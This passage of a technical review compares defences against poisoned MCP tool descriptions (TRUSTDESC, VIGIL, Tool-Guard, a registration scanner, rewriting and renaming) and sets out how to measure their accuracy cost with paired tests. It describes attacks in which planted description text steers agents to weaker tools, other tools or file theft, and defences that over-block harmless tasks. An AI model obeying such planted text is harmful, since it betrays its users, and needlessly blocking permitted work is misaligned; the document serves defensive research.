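The third step checks the draft by running the tool. The system splits the description into claims and drops any that a test run couldn't check. It writes a small task for each remaining claim, has an agent carry it out, and uses a model to compare the log with the claim. For a tool that writes formulas into a spreadsheet, the draft stated that the tool adds a missing equals sign. A test without the sign produced an error, so the final description includes an instruction to add it.

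This last step accounts for about 70% of the time and money. On average, a description took 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents with Gemini 3 Flash, and took 52 seconds and cost 10.6 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The defender does this at installation and presumably again when the code changes. Tools whose calls have real effects, like the hypothetical `reschedule_delivery`, would also need a test mode.

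### A gain of 4.3%, or 3.6 points

Ye and colleagues randomly selected 20 Python and TypeScript servers from a popular list. They dropped eight that were remote or needed paid accounts and took up to five tools from each of the other twelve, for a total of 52. For each tool, a model wrote four tasks, two from the original description and two from the new one. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 208 tasks with each set of descriptions. The researchers read the logs by hand and counted a success only if the agent called the intended tool and achieved the objective.

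| Descriptions | Tasks completed, full version | Tasks completed, without the list of functions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 175 (84.1%) | not applicable |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 187 (89.9%) | 182 (87.5%) |
| Written by Gemini 3 Flash | 184 (88.5%) | 180 (86.5%) |
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 179 (86.1%) | 181 (87.0%) |
| Written by gpt-oss-120b | 180 (86.5%) | 175 (84.1%) |
| Average of the four | 182.5 (87.7%) | 179.5 (86.3%) |

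The paper reports that TRUSTDESC improves task success by 4.3% on average. This is a relative increase, from 175 successful tasks to 182.5, and equals a gain of 3.6 percentage points.

The gain also differs between models. The overlaps reported in the paper imply that Claude's full descriptions gained 12 to 14 tasks and lost at most 2, which chance would rarely produce. GPT-5.2's gained 6 to 9 and lost 2 to 5, which could easily be chance. Ye and colleagues stress that at most two tasks succeeded with the original text alone, but that count favors the new text. A task counts as kept if either the full or the shorter version completes it, so the new text gets two attempts and the original gets one.

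Half of the tasks come from the new descriptions, so some may ask for features that the original text never mentioned. The scoring rule can also fail a run that produces the right result. Asked to put the sum of five cells into a sixth, the agent with the original descriptions used a general tool for writing data instead of the formula tool. It put the right formula in the right cell, but the run counted as a failure because it skipped the formula tool's validation. That rule is defensible for a security paper, but part of the gain could come from calls moving between two tools that can both do the job. Earlier experiments on wording showed that this can happen with no change in accuracy.

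Many of the original descriptions were also weak. Of the 52, seven had no text about arguments, 19 gave only minimal descriptions, and 16 were complete and detailed. TRUSTDESC was therefore compared mostly with weak descriptions, and its gain is no larger than the median gain that Hasan and colleagues got from better writing alone. Ye and colleagues don't report separate results for the 16 well-described tools, which would show whether replacing good descriptions does any harm.

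In one case, the new description improved both security and accuracy. The formula tool rejects certain unsafe formulas, but its author never documented this. With the original description, the agent called the tool, got an error, and wrote the same formula with the general tool, which has no such check. The new description mentions the restriction, so the agent can decline at the start.

The paper's introduction reports the 4.3% gain alongside a 4% rise in running cost, but the two figures come from different versions of the descriptions. The full version produced the gain, raised cost by 0.3% and made tasks 1.7% faster. The shorter version raised cost by 4%. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to failed and redundant calls, and the agent did make 2.4% fewer tool calls with the full version and 1.9% more with the shorter one. They measured cost only on tasks that succeeded with all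 three sets of descriptions, so the figures leave out the cost of failed tasks.

### Weakened tools and doctored code

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the new descriptions help a model avoid an inferior tool. They took one tool from each of the 12 servers and made three worse copies of each, one without its security checks, one with a feature disabled and one with two disabled. TRUSTDESC wrote descriptions for the originals and the copies, and the agent then chose between an original and one copy.

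| Copy | Range across the four description writers | Average share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Security checks removed | 32.5% to 45.5% | 41.6% |
| One feature disabled | 8.5% to 34.6% | 18.8% |
| Two features disabled | 7.5% to 20.8% | 14.2% |

An attacker who copied the original's description would get about 50%, so the agent avoids a tool with missing features quite well, but it does little to avoid one with missing security checks. Descriptions written from code tend to cover what a tool does, so they usually don't mention a check it doesn't perform. The tasks were the same as before and didn't necessarily need the disabled feature, so choosing the weaker copy may sometimes have done no harm.

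The study's evidence on attacks is more limited. The researchers collected seven publicly known poisoned tools, five with overt instructions and two with misleading claims. They compared each tool's old and new descriptions and found that none of the harmful wording remained. They didn't run an agent on these tools, so the test produces no attack success rate.

The paper also tested an attacker who adapts, using Gemini 3 Flash to rename functions and variables in the 12 tools over 15 rounds to make the generated descriptions more attractive. The altered tool won between 44.7% and 67.4% of choices against the original, again with 50% as the neutral point. The rate showed no upward trend (p = 0.87 for a straight line), and the paper concludes that the defence is resilient. The flat trend shows that the attacker wasn't learning, but it doesn't rule out an effect in the best round, and a real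 attacker would publish only the best version. However, the best of 15 rounds would look high by luck alone. If each round involved four tasks per tool, or 48 choices, chance would put about one round in twenty outside the range of 36% to 64%. Only repeating the best round would show whether its effect was real.

TRUSTDESC doesn't work on remote servers whose code the client never sees, and the study excludes them. TRUSTDESC also assumes that the code isn't malicious and relies on other scanners to catch code that is. The prototype handles only Python and TypeScript.

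### Rewriting and renaming with small models

A small model might depend more on the original wording than Gemini 3 Flash does. *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 172 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. For each request, the model had to choose one of several functions and fill in its arguments correctly.

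The study tested eight defences. In *description rewriting*, a code model with 8 billion parameters replaces every description with one based on the tool's code. This is a much simpler version of TRUSTDESC, with no trimming or test run. In *tool obfuscation*, a program replaces the names of tools, and the names inside their code, with uninformative ones. The table gives clean accuracy (accuracy with no attack) and attack success for a simple poisoning attack that adds an instruction to every tool's description.

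| | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Granite 3.2 8B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 92% | 66% | 84% | 78% |
| Clean accuracy, rewritten descriptions | 91% | 55% | 82% | 80% |
| Clean accuracy, obfuscated names | 92% | 48% | 84% | 80% |
| Attack success, no defence | 95% | 23% | 12% | 51% |
| Attack success, rewritten descriptions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, obfuscated names | 94% | 38% | 28% | 19% |

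Rewriting stopped this attack completely, along with a variant that also plants text in the tools' code. For three of the models clean accuracy moved by no more than 2 points. Llama lost 11 points. (The paper's appendix shows this as −17%, because it gives relative changes.)

Even Llama's loss may not be real. With rewriting, Llama scored 67% under the simple attack and 55% with no attack. Because rewriting removes the poisoned text, the model should have seen nearly the same descriptions in both cases, apart from one extra tool that the attacker had added. An extra malicious tool is unlikely to make a model more accurate, so the 55% is probably at least partly noise, or the product of an unlucky set of generated descriptions.

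Renaming the tools is a worse tradeoff. It lowered Llama's accuracy by 18 points but didn't reduce the other three models' accuracy, which is consistent with the Android repair agent's loss of only half a point when researchers masked its tools' names. Renaming also made simple poisoning succeed more often on two of the four models. This obfuscation was meant to counter the variant that plants text in the code, and it cut that attack's success on Qwen3 from 74% to 35%. The attack rarely succeeded on the other three models even without renaming.

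Dolcetti and colleagues gave the models each tool's code along with its description, which they consider realistic for a company that hosts its own tools. Ordinary MCP clients don't provide the code. A model that can read it can recover a date format or a unit that the new description leaves out, so the accuracy loss from rewriting is probably smaller here than it would be for most agents. The code also wasn't independent of the original descriptions, because the researchers had a model generate plausible code for the benchmark's functions. A description written from that code may well repeat much of the information in the original. Programmers writing real code have no reason to encode the whole description in it.

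A third preventive defence is close to blocking, because the agent sees only the one tool most similar to the request. A small embedding model picks that tool by turning text into vectors, which lets a program compare meanings. Clean accuracy fell for every model, by 4 to 21 points. Against simple poisoning, attack success fell for two models and rose for the other two, reaching 99% with Granite 3.3.

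### Deleting every sentence that gives an order

*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defence with five parts. One is a sanitizer, a language model that uses a list of rules to clean both tool descriptions and tool results. The others draft a plan from the user's request alone, propose several ways to carry out each step, check each proposal against the plan, and store the ones that pass.

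Its instructions are to keep the core description and any structured notes on parameters, return values and errors. It must delete any sentence that contains a command, recommendation, prohibition, warning, sign of urgency, suggested parameter value or conditional instruction, and delete when in doubt.

This goes further than the strict filter applied to the invented parcel tool, which deleted only commands. The longer version of that tool's description says that if the depot is closed, the tool books the next working day. That sentence isn't a command, but the rule against "if" followed by "then" could remove it. The information about the fee would also be removed, because it is in the same sentence as a prohibition. The rules also conflict when a parameter note is a command, such as "leave it out unless the customer asks". One rule protects parameter notes and another removes commands,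 so the model has to guess which to apply.

To test the whole system, Lin and colleagues extended AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as banking and travel booking, to 496 tools, many with overlapping functions. They built 959 attacks, 537 with the harmful text in a tool's description and the rest with it in what the tool returns. The table shows the agent's results without any defence and with all of VIGIL.

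| Model | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 79.6% to 74.5% | 16.0% to 27.5% | 73.8% to 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.3% to 40.8% | 12.9% to 18.5% | 58.9% to 12.0% |

VIGIL lowered Qwen3-max's score on harmless tasks by 5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by more than 24, over a third of Gemini's score without it. The paper calls the loss on Gemini moderate and attributes it to a cautious verifier. In the paper's own table, a strict isolation method that limits the agent to a fixed list of tools for each request scored 49.0% on harmless tasks with Gemini, 8 points above VIGIL, although the paper claims that VIGIL beats such methods by a wide margin on that model.

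The study can't show how much of the loss comes from the sanitizer, because Lin and colleagues reported only results under attack when they removed at least four of the five parts one at a time. Without the sanitizer, attack success rose from 8.1% to 24.2% and task success under attack fell from 27.5% to 18.6%. The sanitizer clearly helps during an attack, but how much it reduces task success at other times is unknown. Most users would care more about that reduction, since most requests aren't under attack.

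The results by attack type fit the idea that a filter aimed at commands works less well against exaggeration. VIGIL cut the success rate of implicit tool poisoning, one of the five attack types, from 65% to 24% on Qwen3-max, but only from 54% to 38% on Gemini. It cut the success rate of descriptions that invent a compulsory extra step from about 70% to below 2% on both models.

### Keeping the text and separating the tools

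Tool-Guard, the system in *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), leaves tool descriptions unchanged but alters which ones influence each other. It targets attacks in which one tool's description leads the agent to misuse a different, legitimate tool.

Tool-Guard starts with all tools on one list. When the model proposes a call, Tool-Guard checks two things before running it: whether the tool makes sense for the user's request, and whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier results. If either check fails, it moves the proposed tool to a second list and has the model plan again with the lists kept apart. This separates a legitimate tool from the text that was steering the model towards it, while still letting the agent use the tool if the task needs it. After three failed attempts at the same call, the system stops trying.

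They ran 97 AgentDojo tasks and poisoned about 40% of the tools.

| Model | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.9% to 68.0% | 59.8% to 58.8% | 10.3% to 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.3% to 72.2% | 54.6% to 58.8% | 43.3% to 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% to 78.4% | 57.7% to 50.5% | 32.0% to 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.8% to 62.9% | 27.8% to 37.1% | 52.6% to 0.0% |
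| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69.1% to 69.1% | 72.2% to 67.0% | 4.1% to 1.0% |

With Tool-Guard, the change in scores on harmless tasks ranges from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 9. The gain, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is probably run-to-run variation, because nothing in Tool-Guard's design should make the model better at harmless tasks. In the same paper, Shi and colleagues compared six defences on GPT-4o and listed an undefended score beside each one. Those undefended scores range from 73.2% to 80.4% on the same 97 tasks, a difference of 7 points, which is larger than the loss the defence appears to cause.

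Four fewer tasks succeeded with GPT-4o, and the appendix describes three harmless tasks that the checks blocked. One was to summarize an article from a public channel and send it to a colleague, another was to list the files shared with a certain person, and the third was to find and delete the largest file. Shi and colleagues explain that these requests resemble the attacks, and they attribute the blocking to the checking model rather than the isolation, though the user's task is blocked either way.

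The comparison of reduced versions of Tool-Guard is better evidence because the gaps are larger. With GPT-4o, the full version completed 72.2% of harmless tasks. A version that hid suspected tools from the model, instead of keeping them available on a separate list, completed 62.9%, and a version with only the checks completed 55.7%. Attack success stayed between 2% and 3% in all three. Hiding suspected tools, which is a form of blocking, therefore lowered task completion by about 9 points without improving security. A filter that removed tools whose descriptions didn't match the task also lowered GPT-4o's completion rate by 9 points, and by 20 points in the office-work part of the benchmark.

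Isolation slowed Tool-Guard, which took roughly 3.7 times as long as the undefended agent and used about 1.45 times as many tokens.

It is unclear how strict the isolation was. The method section describes two separate queries, each showing the model one list, but the prompt in the appendix shows both lists together and tells the model to pick from one of them. If the experiments used that prompt, the model could still read all the descriptions, and it is less surprising that it kept its accuracy.

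### False alarms as lost accuracy

Dolcetti and colleagues don't report accuracy for their four detectors because they consider it the same as with no defence. A detector doesn't change any text until it raises an alarm, so this holds only if nobody acts on the alarms. But they also say these defences are meant to stop the system and put it into a state of refusal.

If a filter wrongly stops a share *f* of harmless requests, and its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, an agent with clean accuracy *A* ends up with

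A′ = A × (1 − f)

The detector for poisoned tools caught every poisoned case in both tool-poisoning attacks but also flagged 22% of harmless ones. If accuracy is multiplied by the 78% of harmless cases left unflagged, Qwen3's would fall from 92% to about 72% and Llama's from 66% to about 51%. Rewriting the descriptions stopped the same attacks and lowered no model's accuracy by more than 11 points. Another detector, which checks whether the available tools suit the request, flagged 47% of harmless cases and at most 43% of poisoned ones.

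A defence that alters tool names can raise false alarms too. Dolcetti and colleagues added a secret code to the name of each legitimate tool, so that a client could reject calls to any tool without one. Llama often failed to copy the code exactly, and the check wrongly flagged 50% of its harmless cases. The paper reports 59% clean accuracy for Llama under this defence. The two numbers can't both describe an agent in real use, because if the client stops half of the harmless calls, at most half can succeed.

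*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) provides the clearest test of a filter on real descriptions. Its scanner reads each description when a server registers its tools. It looks for instruction patterns (such as an imperative verb followed by a tool name or a web address), encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. Shaikh and Montaruli ran it on 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, including the GitHub server and the MCP project's own reference servers.

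| Check | Attack scenarios rejected (of 45) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| Longer than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

The length and encoding checks caught nothing the instruction check had missed, and they added three false alarms. Dropping them would leave the same 20 rejections and cut the false alarm rate to 4.8%. Data on the length of real descriptions is rare. Here, only 3 of the 125 exceeded 500 characters, the limit Google suggests to website developers, though these servers are better maintained than most.

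The scanner missed 25 scenarios. In some, the harmful text was outside the description. In others, it was in another language or read like a statement of policy.

Of the nine harmless descriptions the scanner flagged, six named another tool on the same server, with wording like "Use read_text_file instead". Such guidance helps a model choose between similar tools, and the surveys found that most public descriptions lack it. The scanner therefore penalizes good practice. In the invented parcel example, it would probably flag `reschedule_delivery` because its description refers to `get_delivery`.

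The effect of the false alarm depends on what the client does next. If the client rejects the tool, every request that needs it fails. If it deletes the flagged sentence, the agent keeps the tool but can more easily confuse it with its neighbour. If it asks the user to approve the tool, nothing might be lost, provided the user doesn't give up or get used to clicking yes. Shaikh and Montaruli counted alarms but didn't run an agent behind the scanner, so their study doesn't show which of these would happen or how much accuracy would drop.

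At a false-alarm rate of 7.2% per description, an agent with 20 tools would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm if alarms were independent. They probably cluster, because an author who mentions a sibling tool in one description is likely to do so throughout the server. Most users would then see no false alarms, and a few would lose much of a well-documented server.

Shaikh and Montaruli's main experiment shows how a defence can score well without completing the user's task. They ran the attacks through 12 agent frameworks, the software that connects models to tools. One of them, Pydantic AI, doesn't allow two tools with the same name, and 14 of the scenarios reuse a legitimate tool's name. In 250 runs the framework stopped at registration, before any call to the model. The researchers count these runs as resisting the attack, although the user's harmless request also failed. They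 acknowledge that they didn't measure task completion without poisoning.

### Why the results don't line up

These studies measure accuracy differently, so their accuracy losses aren't comparable. Dolcetti and colleagues score a single function call. Ye and colleagues score a task and also require a particular tool. Shi and colleagues and Lin and colleagues score whole tasks, where an agent can recover from a bad call. Shaikh and Montaruli count flagged descriptions.

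Task success under attack has the most misleading name, because Lin and colleagues count a run only if the agent finishes the user's task and the attack fails. With Qwen3-max undefended, the attack succeeded in 73.8% of cases, so the score could not have exceeded 26.2%. Any defence that lowers attack success can therefore raise this score, even if the agent is no better at the user's task. Shi and colleagues count the task and the attack separately. In the Slack part of their benchmark, undefended GPT-4o completed 52% of tasks while the attack succeeded in 81%, so in at least 33% of runs the agent finished the task and the attack succeeded. Lin and colleagues would count all of those runs as failures.

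Only Ye and colleagues report accuracy without an attack as a main result. Dolcetti and colleagues put it in an appendix, and *VIGIL* omits it from its most useful comparison, with and without the sanitizer. All five studies use small samples, and some of the models they test are old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, and a current model might lose less accuracy when a description is missing a sentence, or might be harder to fool even without a defense.

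The gains from rewriting are the hardest result to interpret, because a rewritten description omits the third-party author's text and is also usually clearer and more complete than the original. Neither TRUSTDESC's test nor Dolcetti and colleagues' includes a version in which the same model improves the original text. If that version scored 92% and the one written from code alone scored 88%, then excluding the author's text would have lowered accuracy by 4 points, even though both versions beat an original that scored 84%.

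## How to design a measurement of the accuracy cost

To separate the accuracy lost to a restriction from the accuracy gained by better writing, a tester needs more versions of each description than the security studies tried. The tester runs each version, or *arm*, on the same tasks with the same model and list of tools, changing only the tool metadata.

### Five versions of the same text

Suppose the invented parcel company wants to know what it would lose by cutting every description at 80 characters. For `reschedule_delivery`, the arms would be:

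| Arm | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Original | the author's description and the schema |
| Restricted | the first 80 characters of the description, and the schema |
| Name and schema only | no description |
| Harmless edit | the same facts in other words, at the original's length |
| Free rewrite | a description by a trusted model, with no length limit and no banned wording |

The first two arms give the accuracy cost, and the other three help to explain it.

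The name-and-schema arm shows how much the tasks depend on descriptions. If the model scores 82% with the original text and 81% with no descriptions, a filter could hardly lower accuracy on these tasks, so a small drop would not show that the filter preserves useful text. In Sakizli's test with 16 tools, deleting the descriptions lowered the score by less than a point. If the defence also edits the text inside the schema, this arm should keep only the schema's parameter names and types.

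The free rewrite matters most when the defence is itself a rewrite. The same model should write both versions, and for the free one it should also see the author's description. The accuracy cost then splits in two:

accuracy cost = (free rewrite − restricted) − (free rewrite − original)

The first bracket is the accuracy lost to the restriction, and the second is the accuracy gained from better writing. With the earlier invented scores (84% for the original, 88% for the rewrite from code alone and 92% for the free rewrite), the difference is 4 − 8 = −4 points.

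A single set of rewritten descriptions may raise or lower scores by chance, as Llama's odd scores with Dolcetti and colleagues' rewritten text suggest. Testing two or three independently written sets would show how much of a result is due to chance. The free rewrite can also repeat an attacker's claims, so the tester should run it only on tools whose text someone has checked.

### The equal-length control

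Rewording a prompt can change a model's score even when the meaning stays the same. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) is about this problem and cites earlier work in which unrelated sentences in grade-school maths problems caused large drops in accuracy. Changes to the text can also raise accuracy. When Dolcetti and colleagues planted one of their attacks in every tool's description and code, Granite 3.3's accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. There is no reason to expect an attack to make a model better at its job, so a 5-point shift on their 172 requests can come from chance or simply from changing the text.

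The harmless edit measures that background. For the parcel tool it could be:

```
Changes a parcel's delivery to another date. Call it only once the
customer has accepted the date; to check a delivery without altering
it, use get_delivery. Enter the date as yyyy-mm-dd. Never repeat the
call: every change costs the customer a fee.
```

The harmless edit has the same facts as the original and the same length, 249 characters. If it lowers accuracy by 3 points and the truncated text lowers it by 4, the tester can't attribute much of the loss to the missing facts.

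The reason for matching length comes from studies of defences that add text to a prompt. A defensive prefix changes the prompt's content and also makes it longer. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, reports that Singh and Mittal separated these two effects in a factorial study (one that varies several factors in combination), *Prompt Transformation Effects Do Not Transfer Across Benchmarks or Model Families*. They ran a neutral prefix of equal length and attributed 73% to 86% of the defence's effect to its content. Han also reports their finding that the same defence could help one model and hurt another. Han summarizes the study in a single sentence, without sample sizes or model names, so the percentages are better as an illustration of the method than as an estimate.

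Han ran a similar control on tool descriptions. The attacker had installed a tool that was described as reporting the system's status but in fact stole files. Han added a security label to its description, telling the agent to read the tool's code before calling it and not to call it if the code was unavailable. The control was a placeholder label with the same format and length, 107 Chinese characters, that made the inspection optional. In Claude Code, run with three models, the attack got past the model in every run without a label, in 96.7% of 60 runs with the placeholder and in 10.0% with the real label. The label's length and format clearly don't explain the drop to 10.0%.

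The placeholder wasn't quite neutral, though, because it described the tool as fully registered, with complete configuration entries, which sounds reassuring. That couldn't matter when the attack already succeeded every time, but in a test on harmless tasks it could easily make a model call the tool more often. Neutral text should make no claim about a tool's quality, safety or use. Han also matched the length in characters, but models process tokens, and the three models may split the same text into tokens differently. A tester should count tokens separately for each model.

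How much of an effect comes from length also depends on the model. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) compared prompts containing worked examples with prompts containing random text of the same length, across 12 models. Content accounted for 14% of the change in Gemma 3 12B and 86% in Granite 8B. These figures describe changes in the models' internal representations, and accuracy might behave differently, but the difference between models is a good reason to run the control on every model tested.

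Truncating a tool description removes facts but also shortens the prompt, which can help the model and may hide part of the harm. To control for this, the tester can add a version that pads the truncated description with neutral filler to its original length. If the padded version scores 76% and the unpadded one 78%, the shorter prompt may have recovered 2 points, although the filler may also have distracted the model.

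### Tools that compete for the call

Cutting a tool's description can make a model choose the wrong tool only if the list includes a plausible wrong one. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) notes that the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard often gives a model only a few functions to choose from per request. It also cites studies in which accuracy fell as the catalogue grew or as experimenters added similar tools. In one of these studies, performance clearly declined as the number of tools rose from 1 to 11,100.

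The best catalogue for the test is the one the agent will have in use. The parcel company would include its own tools and those from any servers its staff connect, including similar tools such as `get_delivery`. It would also test requests that no tool should handle. If it plans to truncate only third-party descriptions, the test should leave the descriptions of its own tools whole. The agent may then favour the tools with full descriptions, an effect the test would miss if it truncated every description.

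A tool's position in the list can also decide whether a model chooses it when the wording does little to distinguish the tools, as Li and colleagues found for pairs that differed only in name. The tester should shuffle the list for each task so that the right tool isn't always first, and then use the same order in every arm so that no arm gets an easier one.

### Recording what the model received

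Agent software can change tool metadata before it reaches the model, as Claude Code does with its 2 KB cap. If a tester uses Claude Code to compare original 3 KB descriptions with versions cut to 2 KB, the model receives nearly identical text in both arms, and the measured accuracy loss is near zero.

*Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (Patodiya, 2026) shows how to check for this. Patodiya traced tool results, rather than tool descriptions, through four pinned versions of agent frameworks from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and LangChain. The test software recorded each result at every stage the framework exposed. Where the framework allowed it, the last record was the body of the request to the model provider. Patodiya captured this on the test machine without contacting the provider, so the test cost nothing.

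Across 18 test cases, Patodiya found 13 failures to preserve something a downstream program might need, such as a separate field for structured data or an error flag. Google's framework had none in the main tests. The requirements were strict, so a value that survived only as text could count as lost. The study doesn't show that frameworks alter tool descriptions, but frameworks handle both tool descriptions and tool results, and the same recording method works for either.

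A recorder can also have faults. Patodiya tested the checking program on 12 deliberately damaged cases and 12 harmless variations. It caught 11 of the damaged cases but missed one in which two pieces of text were swapped. After a repair, it caught all 12 damaged cases in a new set. Similarly, in a test of tool descriptions, a program that only checks whether every sentence is present somewhere would miss two tools with swapped descriptions.

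The tester should save the request body for each arm and compare every tool's name, description and schema with the intended text. Hasan and colleagues' published software includes a router that swaps descriptions while the agent runs, and a tester could record the requests after they pass through it. The provider may still rearrange the definitions after receiving them. The number of input tokens it bills gives a rough check, since a shorter description should use fewer tokens.

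All the arms should also use the same route into the prompt, since Sakizli's results show that the route alone can change accuracy.

### Scoring a call, a result or a finished task

Suppose a customer agrees to move a parcel to 9 October. A tester could score the agent's work in four ways.

| Method | What counts as correct | What it can miss or misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact call match | the expected tool with the expected values | fails an agent that takes another valid route |
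| Execution | a call that returns the expected result | passes an agent that repeats the call and charges a second fee |
| End state | the parcel's date is 9 October, with one fee | ignores wasted steps and any side effect nobody checks |
| Model judge | whatever the judge accepts after reading the log | may accept a confident but false final answer |

Exact matching takes little compute, doesn't require running the tools, and directly shows whether the arguments were right. But most tasks allow more than one good sequence of calls. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) scored its agents on whether the next tool matched a single reference answer, and also on *tool F1*, which combines the share of an agent's calls that were appropriate with the share of the appropriate tools that it called. The next-tool score was often lower, because a single reference can be too strict when several tools would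 be good choices.

Han's results show how much the methods' estimates can differ. Han also put the security label on a harmless version of the status tool, with the same name and description. Across 180 runs, the share of runs where agents called the tool fell from 92.8% to 51.7%. Task completion fell only from 98.9% to 96.7%, because the agents got the same information from the command line. The measured loss would be 41 points if scored by the expected call but 2 points if scored by the finished task. The completion figures differ by four runs, so the true loss in task completion could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 5 points.

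The end-state score is closer to what users care about, but it doesn't show that nearly half the runs switched from a tool that only reads the system's status to a command line that can do almost anything, which a security team would want to know. Many tools also have no such substitute. Han tested a tool that nothing else could replace, but it was malicious, so an agent that refused to call it was behaving well. A harmless version of that test would show how much accuracy agents lose when they have no substitute.

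Model judges are useful for free-form answers that a program can't check. Han had the same judge read every log twice and sent disagreements to a person. One judge will often make the same mistake twice, so agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. It would be better for a person to check a random sample of the agreements too. The judge also shouldn't see the tool descriptions in the log, because it could guess the arm from them and might favour the fuller text.

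A tester can reasonably use the end state as the main score and count four kinds of failure in the logs (no call, wrong tool, wrong arguments, extra steps) to show where the loss came from. The tester also has to decide beforehand what to do with runs that crash or time out, because leaving them out would favour any arm that crashes on the hard tasks.

### Benchmarks with room to fall

| Benchmark | Scoring | Success with original text | Problem for this purpose |
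|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, multiple functions | exact call | 66% to 92% (small models) | few competing tools |
| MCP-Universe | end state | 16% to 25% | little room to fall |
| AgentDojo | outcome of the task | 61% to 76% | only 97 harmless tasks |
| OSWorld-MCP | task completion | 16% to 21% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | little room to fall |

Newer models will score higher on all of these. That helps on MCP-Universe, but on the Berkeley set a good model may get nearly everything right from the tool's name alone.

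None of the four was built to test tool descriptions, and probably only a minority of their tasks depend on a particular sentence in one. For each fact in a tool's description, a tester can add one request that needs the fact and a similar one that doesn't, like Li and colleagues' two email requests, which differed only in asking for a copy. The parcel company could test the date format with a request for delivery on 3 April, where the format matters, and another for 4 April, where it doesn't because the day and month are the same number. These tasks exaggerate the average loss, because ordinary requests don't all depend on such details, so the tester should report their results separately.

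A home-made benchmark also needs evidence that it can detect a real difference. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which builds benchmarks for agents from existing datasets, compared two OpenAI models on 552 tasks that it had built and accepted using Claude models. As expected, the newer model did better: GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a difference of 5.3 points with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 8.9. But runs that produced no output counted as failures, and these made up 10% of the older model's runs and 7% of the newer model's, so they might account for over half of the gap. In a test of tool descriptions, the name-and-schema arm provides a similar check, because a score clearly below that of the original descriptions would show that the tasks can detect a loss in accuracy.

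### An example with 500 tasks

Suppose the parcel company runs 500 tasks with the original descriptions and the same 500 with the truncated ones.

| | Correct with truncated text | Wrong with truncated text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with original text | 365 | 45 | 410 |
| Wrong with original text | 25 | 65 | 90 |
| Total | 390 | 110 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 82% to 78%, a loss of 4.0 points. The 70 tasks whose outcome changed account for the whole loss and most of its uncertainty. The formula from Hasan and colleagues' pooled counts gives a standard error of √(70 − 20² / 500) / 500 ≈ 1.7 points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) is about 0.7 to 7.3 points. If the company had used different tasks in each arm, the same scores would have given an interval of −1.0 to 9.0 points. The paired design is more precise because a hard task is hard in both arms.

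McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so truncating probably reduces accuracy. To decide whether the loss is acceptable, the company needs a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss it would accept. The truncated text passes only if the whole interval lies below that margin. With a margin of 5 points it fails, because the interval reaches 7.3. The loss may still be under 5 points, since the best estimate is 4, but the company doesn't have enough data to rule out a larger one. The same data would pass with a margin of 8 points, which is why the company has to set the margin before running the experiment.

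A p-value above 0.05, like those behind Hasan and colleagues' claim that their shorter descriptions are "statistically equivalent", is no substitute for this.

In a non-inferiority test, anything that makes the two arms look alike helps the defence pass. This includes tasks that are too easy, tasks no agent can solve, and a client that silently cuts both versions of a description at the same length. In a test meant to show that a treatment works, such flaws tend to hide the effect the researcher is looking for.

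### How many tasks

The number of tasks needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × d / m²

where *d* is the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the two arms and *m* is the margin, both as fractions. The formula assumes that the restriction truly costs nothing and gives the defence an 80% chance of passing. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% chance. In the example, *d* is 70 / 500 = 0.14.

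| Share of outcomes that differ | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,370 | 610 | 220 |
| 14% | 2,740 | 1,220 | 440 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 630 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The tester has to guess *d* before the experiment or estimate it from a pilot, and published results give a rough range. In Hasan and colleagues' pooled comparison of full and reduced descriptions, 26 of 192 outcomes (14%) differed. The interval for the two OpenAI models in *Benchmark Factory* implies a *d* of about 19%, which is plausible for a change as large as switching models.

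Solved for the margin, the formula gives the smallest one that a given test could use. With *d* at 0.14, the 208 tasks in the TRUSTDESC study can rule out only losses above about 7 points, and Dolcetti and colleagues' 172 requests only losses above about 8. Neither team set a margin, so this isn't a criticism of their claims, but tests this small can't show that a defence lowers accuracy by only a point or two.

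If the restriction does have some cost, the test needs far more tasks to show that the cost is below the margin. With a true loss of *t*, the formula becomes

n = 7.84 × (d − t²) / (m − t)²

If the true loss is 2 points and the margin is 5, the test needs about 1,220 tasks, compared with 440 if there is no loss. Most restrictions probably reduce accuracy somewhat, so 440 is optimistic.

### Repeated runs and several models

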